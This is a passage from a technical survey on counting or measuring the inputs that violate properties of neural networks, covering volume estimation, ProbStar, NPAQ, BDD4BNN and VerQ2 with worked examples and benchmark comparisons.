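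*Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) gives an algorithm that can measure such projections directly. The algorithm replaces the continuous region with a fine grid and adds random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining solutions. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether any are left. It estimates the original size of the solution set from the number of constraints it can add before no solutions remain.

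The error in this method is a chosen fraction γ of the volume of a box around all solutions. If the box is the input region and γ is 0.01, the estimate of R is accurate to within 0.01 with high probability. That would be enough to compare the Parkinson's networks on their example region, where R is 0.989 for one and 0.749 for the other, but not to distinguish R = 0.999 from R = 1. A smaller γ makes the estimate more accurate but takes more time.

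The tool ttc by Shaw and colleagues instead turns the formula into a list of polytopes, any of which may contain a solution. It estimates the volume of each one separately, but it can't simply add them up because they may overlap. To handle this, it maintains a set of random points that represents the union so far. In the earlier example of two overlapping squares, each with area 400, suppose it keeps one point per unit of area:

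- The first square contributes about 400 points.
- Before adding the second square, the tool deletes the stored points that lie inside it, which leaves about 300.
- It then draws about 400 new points from the second square, for a total of about 700, which is the area of the union.

In *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026) point out that ttc's theoretical guarantees don't hold for the program as people run it. The guarantees assume good volume estimates and random points, but the random walks needed to produce them would be far too long, so the program stops them early.

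They also prove that a small sampling error can ruin the result. Suppose 20 bodies share a common core, and each has a separate "petal" that makes up 5% of its volume. Together the petals are slightly larger than the core. A sampler that never returns a point from a petal misses only 5% of each body, which is a small error by the usual measure. But an estimator that relies on this sampler gets points only from the core, so it returns about half of the union's true volume.

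Banerjee and colleagues propose Alpona, an algorithm that avoids this by requiring a stronger property from the sampler. They prove that hit-and-run has this property after enough steps, and that the number of volume estimates grows only in proportion to the number of bodies. They also say that ttc usually performs much better than its worst case.

Splitting a network's input space by activation pattern avoids counting any volume twice, because the pieces overlap at most on their boundaries. A general formula tool may lose this advantage if it rewrites the network's formula into overlapping cases.

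### Weighted model integration

Weighted model integration replaces the volume with the integral of a density that is larger where inputs are more common. Chistikov and colleagues attribute the method to Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck and describe its definition.

The method treats each inequality in the formula as a true-or-false variable. The formula may also contain extra true-or-false variables, such as one that indicates whether a sensor is working. Each inequality and each extra variable can have one weight for being true and another for being false, and these weights may depend on the real-valued inputs. For every combination of truth values that satisfies the formula's logic, the method multiplies the corresponding weights and integrates the product over the polytope that the combination describes, then adds up the integrals. If all weights are 1 and there are no extra variables,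 the result is the ordinary volume.

In the running example, suppose that large values of x1 are more common and the density is 2x1. This is a valid probability density because its integral over the unit square is 1. The integrals over the violating polygons are

1/3 + 3/32 + 3/32 = 25/48 ≈ 0.52.

A random input from this distribution therefore violates the property 52% of the time, compared with 31% for a uniform distribution. The rate is higher for the same network and polygons because the largest polygon lies on the right side of the square, where the density is highest.

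The tool in *Software for Exact Integration of Polynomials over Polyhedra* integrates polynomials such as 2x1 exactly over a polytope, using methods similar to those for volumes. A bell curve is not a polynomial, so tools must either approximate it with polynomials or integrate it numerically. In both cases, the computed probability may be inexact even if the polytopes are exact.

### Applications to neural networks

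In *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Downing (2023) judged that symbolic methods for full-precision networks gave reasonably precise results but were hard to scale.

Downing proposed an estimate that takes less computation and doesn't require a polytope for each activation pattern. It calculates a range for each output and uses VINCI to find the share of the resulting box in which the correct class has the highest output. In the running example, h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 1, so their sum y appears to range from 0 to 2. Three quarters of this range exceeds 1/2, so the method estimates R as 0.25, whereas the true value is 0.69.

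The estimate is so poor because it ignores how the neurons depend on each other. y never actually exceeds 1, and its values are not evenly spread. Downing expected a loss of information and planned to reduce it by splitting the analysis according to whether neurons are on or off. Splitting the example at both neurons and giving each of the four cases a probability of 1/4 raises the estimate of R to 0.56. This is much closer, but splitting a large network this way would bring back the original problem of too many cases.

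Probabilistic star sets keep the exact pieces. A star set has a centre c, a matrix V and a list of inequalities on a vector α. It contains every point c + Vα for which α satisfies the inequalities. In the running example, α is the input (x1, x2), and the inequalities initially define the unit square. Applying the first layer's weights and biases changes c and V so that c + Vα becomes (x1 + x2 − 1, x1 − x2), but does not change the inequalities.

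*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) describes how the analysis splits the set at each ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case, much like symbolic execution. After both neurons, the example has four stars, whose inequalities are the four path conditions. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool based on star sets, notes that these operations are easier on stars than on ordinary descriptions of polyhedra.

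ProbStar, introduced in 2023, adds a normal distribution for α. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines the probability of a star as the probability that α satisfies the star's inequalities. Adding up these probabilities for the violating stars gives the probability of a violation, much as adding up areas did above. *StarV* (Tran, Choi and colleagues) combines this kind of analysis with yes/no verification in a single tool.

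In practice, ProbStar can discard stars with very low probability to save time. The result is then a range, because the discarded inputs could be safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues tested it in 2026 against their own method, which divides the input space into boxes. They used two groups of networks:

- The ACAS Xu networks, which belong to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons. Both methods ignored pieces with a probability below 0.00001.
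- The rocket-landing controllers have 9 inputs and 5 layers of 20 neurons. Here the cut-off was 0.001.

The table gives the width of the range for the probability of safety, and the time taken without parallel computing. A width of 0 would be an exact answer, and 1 would be no information.

| Network | ProbStar: width | ProbStar: time | Li and colleagues: width | Li and colleagues: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
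| ACAS Xu 1-6 | 0.063 | 2,840 s | 0.015 | 124 s |
| ACAS Xu 2-9 | 0.120 | 6,716 s | 0.046 | 819 s |
| ACAS Xu 5-3 | 0.046 | 1,307 s | 0.027 | 337 s |
| Rocket 0, property 2 | 0.832 | 598 s | 0.263 | 85 s |
| Rocket 1, property 2 | 0.357 | 320 s | 0.079 | 23 s |

For ACAS Xu 1-6, ProbStar puts the probability that the network is safe between 0.934 and 0.997, and Li and colleagues' method puts it between 0.985 and 1. If both ranges are correct, the probability is between 0.985 and 0.997. Li and colleagues chose their method's settings by trying 250 combinations on this network, so the result may overstate how well their method performs. But their method also gave narrower ranges than ProbStar on the other eight ACAS Xu networks in the test.

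The widths also give a rough indication of how many activation patterns there are. If ProbStar's range for network 2-9 comes entirely from discarded stars, ProbStar must have discarded at least 12,000, since each had a probability below 0.00001. A range of 0.832 for one of the rocket controllers means that the stars ProbStar kept account for only about a sixth of the probability. The rocket controllers have a third as many neurons as the ACAS Xu networks, so size alone can't explain the wider ranges. They have more inputs, and ProbStar used a cut-off a hundred times higher for them, but the published results don't separate the two effects.

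## Counting inputs of binarised networks

Volume methods treat a network's inputs as real numbers. The binarised networks in this section have input variables with only two possible values each, such as the pixels of a black-and-white image, so a model counter can count the inputs that violate the property being checked.

### A neuron as a threshold test

Every weight in a binarised network is +1 or −1, and so is the output of every hidden neuron. Multiplying an input by its weight gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they differ. If m of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights, the products sum to m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The neuron outputs +1 if this sum is large enough and −1 otherwise, so it tests whether at least k inputs agree with their weights, for some threshold k.

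In the hidden layers, the biases and the constants that rescale each sum (a step called batch normalisation) are still real numbers, but they only affect the threshold at which a neuron turns on. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, a neuron with three inputs turns on if at least 1.065 of them agree. Since the number of agreeing inputs is a whole number, this is the same as "at least 2". After this step, the analysis uses only whole numbers, so no rounding errors arise.

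Suppose a neuron has five inputs, the weights +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, and a threshold of 3, so that it turns on when at least three inputs match their weights. With 1 standing for +1 and 0 for −1, the input vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) matches the weights in the first, third and fifth positions, so the neuron turns on. Ten input vectors match in exactly three positions, five in four and one in all five, so 16 of the 32 possible vectors turn the neuron on.

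*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same test can describe an input region. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of positions in which they differ. The inputs within distance 2 of (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) are those that agree with it in at least three positions, and they are the same 16 inputs.

### From layers to clauses

Baluta and colleagues give an example of a whole network with three input bits, five hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron is on if at least two bits are 1. Each of the other four needs only one agreeing bit, so it is off for exactly one input: (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) respectively. The output is 1 if all five hidden neurons are on and 0 otherwise. Four inputs turn on the first neuron, but one of them, (1, 1, 0), turns off the last, so three of the eight possible inputs give an output of 1.

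The output neuron tests the values of the hidden neurons, not the network's inputs, so the formula has a variable for each hidden neuron. The tests in each layer use the variables from the layer before. In a network with several classes, comparing the scores of two classes is also a threshold test.

Boolean counters need these tests written as clauses. For the five-input neuron, at least three inputs agree exactly when every group of three contains at least one that agrees. There are ten such groups, so the condition for "on" takes ten clauses, and the condition for "off" takes another ten. The same encoding would need about 2 × 10²⁹ clauses for a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50.

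NPAQ, the tool by Baluta and colleagues, instead uses the sorting circuits mentioned earlier. A circuit moves the agreeing inputs to the front, and the neuron is on if the k-th place holds an agreeing input. For a fixed threshold, the number of clauses grows in proportion to the number of inputs. NPAQ's formulas still had up to about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses, but each took at most a minute to produce.

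### Estimating the count with parity constraints

Exact counting for binarised networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula, so NPAQ settles for an estimate. It uses ApproxMC, an approximate counter that works as follows:

1. Use a solver to list solutions one at a time. If there are only a few, the count is exact and the work is done.
2. Otherwise, flip a coin for each input variable to decide whether to select it. Require the number of 1s among the selected variables to be odd, or to be even, depending on another coin flip. About half of the solutions meet this parity constraint.
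3. Add more random parity constraints until few enough solutions remain to list them all.
4. If n solutions remain after m constraints, estimate the total as n × 2ᵐ.

The m constraints divide the solutions into 2ᵐ cells, and the counter counts the solutions in only one of them. The number of constraints needed grows slowly with the number of solutions. About 54 are enough to reduce 2⁶⁰ solutions, more than a billion billion, to around 64 per cell.

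The 16 solutions for the five-input neuron can illustrate the method, although a real counter would just list them. Suppose the first constraint selects x1 and x4, and the second selects x2, x3 and x5. Requiring an odd number of 1s in the first group leaves eight solutions. Also requiring an odd number in the second group leaves three, so the estimate is 3 × 4 = 12. The other three cells contain two, five and six solutions and would give estimates of 8, 20 and 24. The four estimates average 16, the true count, though none of them equals it.

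Parity constraints are useful because they split the solutions roughly in half even when the solutions are similar. Fixing a single input would be less reliable. In the example, 11 of the 16 solutions have x1 = 1, so keeping only these and doubling would give an estimate of 22.

Each solution has a 50% chance of meeting a random parity constraint, independently of any other single solution, so the standard deviation of a cell's size is at most the square root of its average. The typical error is at most 50% when the average is four solutions and at most 10% when it is 100. Larger cells therefore give better estimates, but the solver has to find more solutions.

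A single run can still give an estimate far from the true count. The standard remedy is to repeat the process with new random constraints and take the median estimate, which is far off only if about half of the runs are.

ApproxMC comes with the guarantee described earlier for approximate counters. For a true count N, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, its estimate c satisfies

N / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) × N

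with probability at least 1 − δ. NPAQ's default settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which are quite loose. For a true count of 1,000, the estimate lies between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. If there are no solutions at all, the solver proves this in the first step.

Tighter settings take much longer. Baluta and colleagues tried several on three formulas with counts between about 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 increased the time from about 16 to 20 minutes to between three and nine hours. Reducing δ to 0.05 as well increased it to between 8 and 22 hours. The estimates changed by no more than about 10%.

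### NPAQ's three applications

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with between 4,692 and 53,010 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. The others predicted from 66 yes/no features of census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas (97.1%) within 24 hours each. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest type of network.

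The first application was robustness. For each of 30 digit images, NPAQ estimated how many versions with a few altered pixels change the network's prediction. The table shows the average share of altered images that do so.

| Hidden neurons per layer | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels flipped | 5 pixels flipped | Timeouts with 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 of 30 |
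| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 of 30 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 of 30 |

The 38.70% for the most accurate network comes from only 13 images, so it's hard to compare with the other rows. Baluta and colleagues conclude that the first network has fewer violating inputs than the others for up to five flipped pixels, but in their own figures the third network has fewer than the first with two, three and four.

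They also tested adversarial training, in which the training data includes inputs that fool the network. Of 16 networks trained this way, 11 had a higher estimated number of violating inputs than the corresponding ordinary network. The true numbers may also be higher, but the guarantee does not establish this. If two estimates can each be off by a factor of 1.8, they must differ by a factor of more than 1.8² = 3.24 to prove which true count is larger. The largest increase among the 11 was a factor of 1.86.

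The robustness regions are also small enough to check one input at a time, although Baluta and colleagues say they are too large for this. Only 5,051 images lie within two pixel flips of a 100-pixel image, and about 75 million differ from it in exactly five pixels. An ordinary computer could run one of these networks on all 75 million in minutes and produce an exact count.

The other two applications do need symbolic counting. One concerns trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a certain pattern of pixels, the trigger. There are 2⁹⁶ images with the trigger, far too many to list. NPAQ estimated the share of them that the network assigns to the chosen class.

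The counts over all possible inputs differed greatly from the results on test images. One network predicted the attacker's class for 77.70% of the test images with the trigger but only 0.19% of all possible images with it. The researchers also compared three stages of training for each of 20 combinations of network type and target class. The stage with the best result on test images also had the highest count in only ten of the 20 combinations.

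The attack may still be strong, because almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images are random patterns of black and white pixels that look nothing like digits. An attacker who adds the trigger to real digits would care about the 77.70%.

The third application was fairness. The formula contains two copies of the network, and their inputs describe two people who differ in only one feature, such as gender. In one network, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income category for 9.13% of the possible inputs and lowered it for 2.07%. In the largest network, the same change raised it for 5.84% and lowered it for 10.19%. Many possible inputs describe nobody who exists, so these percentages don't measure how often the change would affect the prediction for real people.

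The fairness results also allow a check on NPAQ's accuracy. NPAQ separately estimated how often the prediction rises, falls or stays the same, and these three shares should add up to 100%. In the 12 published cases, the sum was between 98.4% and 103.1%. This suggests that the estimates were much more accurate than the guarantee requires, although errors in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out.

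### Exact counts from decision diagrams

BDD4BNN, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, counts inputs exactly. It translates the network into binary decision diagrams, in which each node branches on the value of one variable and every route ends at "true" or "false". Routes merge when the rest of the decision is the same, so a diagram can be much smaller than a tree of all cases.

For the five-input neuron, each node needs to record only how many inputs have agreed so far and how many have not. A route can stop at three agreements, when the neuron is certain to be on, or at three disagreements, when it is certain to be off. This takes 9 nodes instead of the 31 in a full tree. The program counts the solutions by working backwards from the ends of the routes. If the first input agrees, the other four can turn the neuron on in 11 ways, and if it doesn't, they can do so in 5, for a total of 16.

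The diagram for a single neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs at most 2,550 nodes. Combining many neurons is harder, because the combined diagram can be far larger than the diagrams for its parts. BDD4BNN limits this growth by considering only the hidden patterns that inputs in the region can produce. It outputs one diagram per class.

When the region is the whole input space, the running time and the number of nodes grow steeply with the number of inputs. A network with 16 inputs took less than a second and produced about 19,000 nodes. One with 36 inputs took three hours and produced 153 million nodes, and one with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. Larger networks are feasible when the region is smaller. The table gives averages for regions around ten digit images.

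| Pixels flipped, up to | 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons in one layer | 784 inputs, 180 hidden neurons in four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,295 nodes, 0.7 s | 3,128 nodes, 5.5 s |
| 3 | 106,754 nodes, 23 s | 22,120 nodes, 5.7 s |
| 4 | 1.6 million nodes, 653 s | 86,413 nodes, 6.6 s |
| 5 | 16 million nodes, 17,399 s (one timeout) | 556,774 nodes, 12 s |
| 6 | out of memory for all ten images | 2.9 million nodes, 238 s |

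The network with more inputs was easier. Its first layer has only 30 neurons, and Zhang and colleagues think the number of neurons per layer is probably the main influence on difficulty. With up to six flips, this network's regions contain about 3 × 10¹⁴ images, so here the diagrams give a count that running the network on every image could not produce in a reasonable time.

Once the diagrams exist, counting takes time proportional to their size. The same diagrams can also be used to answer other questions, such as which wrong classes the network predicts. In the 784-input network, all violating inputs within two flips of an image of the digit 1 are assigned to class 2.

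Zhang and colleagues also compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on 120 robustness problems. BDD4BNN solved all of them and NPAQ solved 115. On those 115, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast, based on the averages for each network and distance.

When checked against the exact counts, 26 of NPAQ's 115 estimates fell outside the factor of 1.8. This is 22.6%, slightly more than the permitted 20%, but it is compatible with the guarantee, because a method that fails 20% of the time would be expected to miss about 23 times out of 115. The misses do show that users shouldn't assume the estimates are always much better than promised, although the fairness results might suggest this.

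### Counts with checkable proofs

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) improved approximate counting with a counter that avoids the large clause encodings and produces a certificate that a separate program can check.

The underlying solver handles each neuron's threshold test directly, without the sorting circuits and their helper variables. It tracks how many inputs agree with their weights and how many are still undecided. The five-input neuron, for example, is on once three inputs agree and off once three disagree. If another part of the formula requires the neuron to be on and two inputs already disagree, the remaining three must agree. The counting algorithm is still ApproxMC, with the same guarantee.

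The certificate records the number of parity constraints and the solutions that remained in the cell. The checker confirms that each recorded solution is valid, then generates and checks a proof that the cell contains no others. The checker itself has been formally verified. But no certificate can guarantee that the random constraints gave an accurate result, so a certified count is still an estimate with a tolerance and a failure probability.

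During development, the proofs exposed an error in the new solver that led to wrong deductions about neurons that are off. The error would have been hard to find with conventional tests.

Yang and colleagues tested their counter on 960 robustness problems from NPAQ's benchmark, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and 5,000 seconds for each tool. It produced certified counts for 827 problems (86%), while an earlier certified counter that used the clause encoding produced them for 41 (4%). On the problems that both could certify, of which there were at most 41, the new counter was 218 times as fast on average.

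The difference is so large mainly because the older certificates had to record the value of every helper variable. Without certificates, the new counter solved 868 problems, the standard version of ApproxMC solved 770, and Ganak, an exact counter, solved 424. Handling neurons directly therefore helps with counting alone, but much less than it helps with certified counting.

Deciding whether a violating input exists remains far easier than counting all of them. The new solver decided this for all 960 problems in at most 75 seconds each. The benchmark uses the same small regions as before, with at most five flipped pixels. It is fair for comparing counters, but it doesn't show how they would perform on regions with too many inputs to list.

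### What binarisation costs

The networks that these tools can handle are not very accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy on handwritten digits ranged from 12% for a network with 9 input pixels, barely better than guessing, to 88% for one with 784. Ordinary small networks usually reach about 98% on the original greyscale images. Converting the images to black and white discards information, so two-valued weights don't account for the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues list accuracies only for binarised networks, so their results don't separate the two effects.

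The counts also apply only to the binarised network. If a developer trains an ordinary network and then binarises it, the two can disagree on many inputs, and Zhang and colleagues note that properties of the original don't necessarily hold for the binarised one. The input regions also differ, because flipping a pixel from black to white is a drastic change, whereas robustness for greyscale images usually concerns slight changes in brightness.

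This is less of a problem if the binarised network is the one deployed. Such networks need little memory and run fast, which makes them attractive for small devices. If the device runs exactly the network in the formula and converts its inputs in the same way, the count describes the actual program rather than an idealised version.

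## Counting inputs of fixed-point networks

Small devices also run fixed-point networks, whose numbers can take more than two values. VerQ2, the tool used in the Parkinson's example, counts violating inputs for these networks. In the networks it verifies, a number can take 256 values, from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. Downing and colleagues write that, as far as they know, VerQ2 was the first quantitative verifier for quantised networks with more than binary precision.

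*QVIP* (2022) had already reduced the yes/no question for such networks to linear constraints over whole numbers. VerQ2 also uses whole-number constraints, but builds them separately for each path.

### Moving the rounding out of the way

Multiplying every number by 16 turns it into a whole number from −128 to 127. The product of two such numbers is in units of 1/256, so the network must round it to the nearest 1/16. For 2.75 × 0.3125, the whole numbers are 44 and 5, and their product is 220. Dividing by 16 gives 13.75, which rounds to 14, so the network's answer is 14/16 = 0.875 instead of the exact 0.859375. Each neuron adds up its products and its bias before rounding, and exact halves round up.

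Linear constraints can't express rounding directly. VerQ2 replaces each comparison that involves a rounded value with an equivalent one that doesn't. If e is a neuron's sum before rounding, r is the rounded sum and x is a whole number, the rules are:

| Comparison | Equivalent without rounding |
|---|---|
| r < x | e < 16x − 8 |
| r ≤ x | e < 16x + 8 |
| r > x | e ≥ 16x + 8 |
| r ≥ x | e ≥ 16x − 8 |

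For example, r ≤ 0 is the same as e < 8, because 7 rounds down to 0 and 8 rounds up to 1. Since e is in units of 1/256, a neuron is off whenever its exact sum is below 1/32, and the constraints reproduce this threshold exactly. A real-valued ReLU is off only if the sum is 0 or less.

Later layers need the rounded value itself. VerQ2 represents it by a new whole-number variable n with the constraint 16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8, which has exactly one solution for each e.

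The variables that represent rounded sums make the counting harder. In real arithmetic, extra neurons add no dimensions because the analysis can replace their values with linear expressions in the inputs. A rounded sum is not a linear expression, so its variable adds a dimension to the constraints.

### Three branches per neuron

Fixed-point numbers have a largest value, and these networks replace any larger sum with that value instead of letting it wrap around. Each hidden neuron therefore has three branches:

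- If e < 8, its value is 0.
- If e ≥ 2,024, its value is 127, the upper limit.
- If 8 ≤ e < 2,024, its value is a new variable n.

Output neurons have the same branches, except that the lower limit is −128. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows as 3ⁿ, where n is the number of neurons. A network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons and two outputs has 32 neurons, which gives 3³², or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵, calls. Downing and colleagues report that real networks and local regions need far fewer calls.

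The two shortcuts mentioned earlier further reduce the number of solver calls. The first assigns each value one of eight sign labels, such as "positive", "zero or positive" or "unknown". Suppose a neuron in the second layer has two inputs with weights −3 and −5 and a bias of −1. Its inputs come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative, and its sum must therefore be negative. VerQ2 can take the first branch without calling the solver or adding a constraint. If the second weight were 5, the label would be "unknown" and VerQ2 would need the solver, because the labels don't record how large the values are.

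With the second shortcut, the stored input settles one of the three branches, so the solver has to check at most two. In tests on small networks that classify iris flowers, each shortcut reduced the running time, and using both reduced it further. The gain grew with the number of neurons.

### The running example on a grid

Suppose the inputs of the running example can only be multiples of 1/4, so the region contains 5 × 5 = 25 inputs. With two binary digits after the point, the scaling factor is 4 instead of 16. Writing a = 4x1 and b = 4x2, the first neuron's sum before rounding is

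e = 4a + 4b − 16.

The neuron is off if e < 2, which for whole numbers a and b means a + b ≤ 4. Otherwise, the new variable n must satisfy 4n − 2 ≤ e < 4n + 2, and the only solution is n = a + b − 4. The weights in this network are all 1, −1 or 0, so every sum is a multiple of 1/4 and rounding changes nothing. If the format's range extends beyond 1, the sums never reach the upper limit.

The output y for each input is:

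| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1/4 | x2 = 1/2 | x2 = 3/4 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x1 = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x1 = 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An input violates the property if y exceeds 1/2, which is true for 7 of the 25 inputs, or 28%. If y = 1/2 also counted as a violation, the 5 grid inputs with that value would raise the count to 12, or 48%. The violating region covers 5/16 of the square, or 31.25%, under either definition, because the points where y = 1/2 form lines, which have no area.

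The difference shrinks on finer grids:

| Spacing | Inputs | y > 1/2 | y ≥ 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25 | 7 (28.0%) | 12 (48.0%) |
| 1/16 | 289 | 88 (30.4%) | 105 (36.3%) |
| 1/128 | 16,641 | 5,184 (31.2%) | 5,313 (31.9%) |

With the 1/16 spacing that VerQ2's networks use, the choice between "exceeds" and "at least" still changes the result by about six percentage points. An area can't substitute for a count at this precision, even in a network without rounding errors.

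For a classifier, the same problem arises when two classes tie for the highest output. Ties may be fairly common, because fixed-point outputs have only 256 possible values and any two outputs that reach the upper limit are equal. Downing and colleagues define the predicted class as the one with the highest output, which leaves the prediction undefined when classes tie. A count describes a real device only if the property resolves ties the way the device does.

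### Choosing a counter

VerQ2 counts the inputs in the region once, at the start. Symbolic execution produces a tree of paths, and at the end of each path VerQ2 counts the solutions to the constraints that describe the network's whole computation along that path. These are called leaf constraints because they sit at the leaves of the tree. Downing and colleagues compared four tools that count whole-number solutions.

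Two of the tools, LattE and barvinok, use Barvinok's algorithm, which represents a set of points by a short formula instead of listing them. In one dimension, it can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000,000 by the sum 1 + z + z² + ... + z¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This sum equals (1 − z¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹)/(1 − z), which approaches 1,000,001, the number of points, as z approaches 1. In higher dimensions, the algorithm adds and subtracts such fractions for simple cones, much as Lawrence's method adds and subtracts simplices.

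*Computing convex hulls and counting integer points with polymake* (2014) notes that the running time is polynomial if the number of dimensions is fixed. In practice, it rises steeply with the number of dimensions. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) reports that LattE could handle up to about 16 dimensions, but only 7 for hard random problems.

The third tool, ABC, builds an automaton that accepts exactly the solutions of the constraints, then counts the solutions without going through them one by one. The fourth, Z3, is an SMT solver that finds one solution at a time. After each solution, VerQ2 adds a constraint that excludes it and calls Z3 again, until no solutions are left.

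ABC was best for counting the inputs in a region, taking 0.01 seconds for every region size tested. Z3 took 0.22 seconds with one free input, which had 17 possible values, and 80 seconds with four free inputs that could each change by up to 0.2.

LattE and barvinok couldn't solve even simple cases of the leaf constraints within an hour. Downing and colleagues don't explain why, but the extra variables are a likely reason. With two free inputs and 20 neurons on the middle branch, the constraints have 22 dimensions, more than LattE could usually handle.

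Z3 and ABC could both count leaf constraints. The test used iris networks of 16 sizes, with ten regions for each and a limit of 600 seconds per region:

| Iris networks | Regions | Exact with Z3 | Exact with ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| Two hidden layers | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Three hidden layers | 40 | 27 | 40 |

Z3 was faster than ABC for every network size, averaging 49 seconds against ABC's 265, so Downing and colleagues chose it for VerQ2. But ABC gave exact counts for all 100 regions of the deeper networks, while Z3 did so for only 75. Z3's times were shorter partly because it sometimes stopped early without an exact count. For the networks with three layers of 15 neurons, Z3 averaged 110 seconds over ten tests and gave one exact count. With that average, at most one of the other nine tests can have reached the time limit, so Z3 must have returned "unknown"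 in at least eight.

An unfinished count still gives a sound bound. VerQ2 uses Z3 to count violating inputs, so stopping early gives a lower bound on their number and thus an upper bound on R. ABC counted correctly classified inputs in this test, and its unfinished counts give a lower bound on R. Running both would bound R from both sides. VerQ2 uses only Z3 at the leaves, so it reports only the upper bound. This is less useful for safety, because R could be 0.5 even when the upper bound is 0.99.

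Each of these regions contained only 17 × 17 = 289 inputs, and running the network on all of them would take a fraction of a second. The test compares the counters with each other, but showing that symbolic counting is worthwhile would require larger regions.

### Larger regions

The main experiment used Parkinson's networks of the same 16 sizes, from 15 to 70 hidden neurons. Downing and colleagues let 11 of the 22 measurements vary by up to 0.2 and tested ten regions for each network, with a limit of 30 minutes per region. They published the results of three tests on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons:

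| Inputs in the region | Violating inputs | R |
|---|---|---|
| 3,373,232,128 | none | exactly 1 |
| 2,951,578,112 | exactly 374 | 0.9999999 |
| 3,855,122,432 | at least 10,179 | at most 0.9999974 |

The second result is hard to obtain by sampling because only one input in about 7.9 million violates the property. A tester would need nearly 24 million random inputs for a 95% chance of finding one violation, and far more to estimate how many there are.

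Over all 160 tests, VerQ2 proved that 114 regions contained no violating input, gave an exact R below 1 for five and gave only an upper bound for 41. The table compares its average times with those of exhaustive enumeration, which runs the network on every input in the region, and Provero, a sampling tool from *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021). Provero decides with a chosen confidence whether the share of violating inputs is below a threshold.

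| VerQ2's result | Tests | VerQ2 | Enumeration (estimated) | Provero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 114 | 56 s | 22.5 hours | 1,800 s |
| exact R below 1 | 5 | 74 s | 25.1 hours | 1,800 s |
| upper bound only | 41 | 1,088 s | 25.4 hours | 1,715 s |

These results are strongest for proving that no violating input exists, which ordinary verifiers can also do. VerQ2 counted the violating inputs exactly in five of the 46 regions that it could not prove fully robust.

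This is probably in large part because Z3 finds one solution at a time. If the third region in the table of examples used the full 30 minutes, VerQ2 found about six violating inputs per second. A region of three billion inputs with R = 0.95 contains 150 million violating inputs, and at this rate, finding them all would take most of a year. VerQ2 can therefore give an exact R for large regions only if R is extremely close to 1. It could give the exact R of 0.749 in the Parkinson's example because that region contains only 1,089 inputs.

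### How strong the baselines are

Nobody ran the exhaustive enumeration to the end. Downing and colleagues estimated its running time by multiplying the measured average time per input by the number of inputs. Their estimate of 22.5 hours for regions of about three billion inputs implies roughly 27 microseconds per input. That is slow for networks that need at most about 2,100 multiplications per input, since a modern processor core can do billions per second. An optimised program could probably check each region in under an hour, and it would give an exact count in all 160 tests.

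VerQ2 might still be faster for the 119 regions it solved, but not more than a thousand times faster. Its advantage should grow with the number of free inputs, because each additional one multiplies the work of enumeration by seven or eight. If all 22 measurements could vary by this much, there would be at least 10¹⁸ inputs, and no optimisation would make enumeration practical. The experiment doesn't show how VerQ2 would perform on such a region.

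Downing and colleagues also compared VerQ2 with random sampling, giving both the same time on each test. VerQ2 did better overall, even when the fully robust regions were excluded. In an earlier version of the experiment with a ten-minute limit, Downing reported that the symbolic method did better than sampling in over half of the cases, either by giving an exact result or by finding more violating inputs.

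The comparison with Provero is harder to interpret. The original tool doesn't support fixed-point inputs or regions defined by inequalities, so Downing and colleagues re-implemented its algorithm. Provero also requires a threshold from the user, so they added a search that started at 0.5 and narrowed the range for R step by step. The search was designed to stop once the range was no wider than 0.001.

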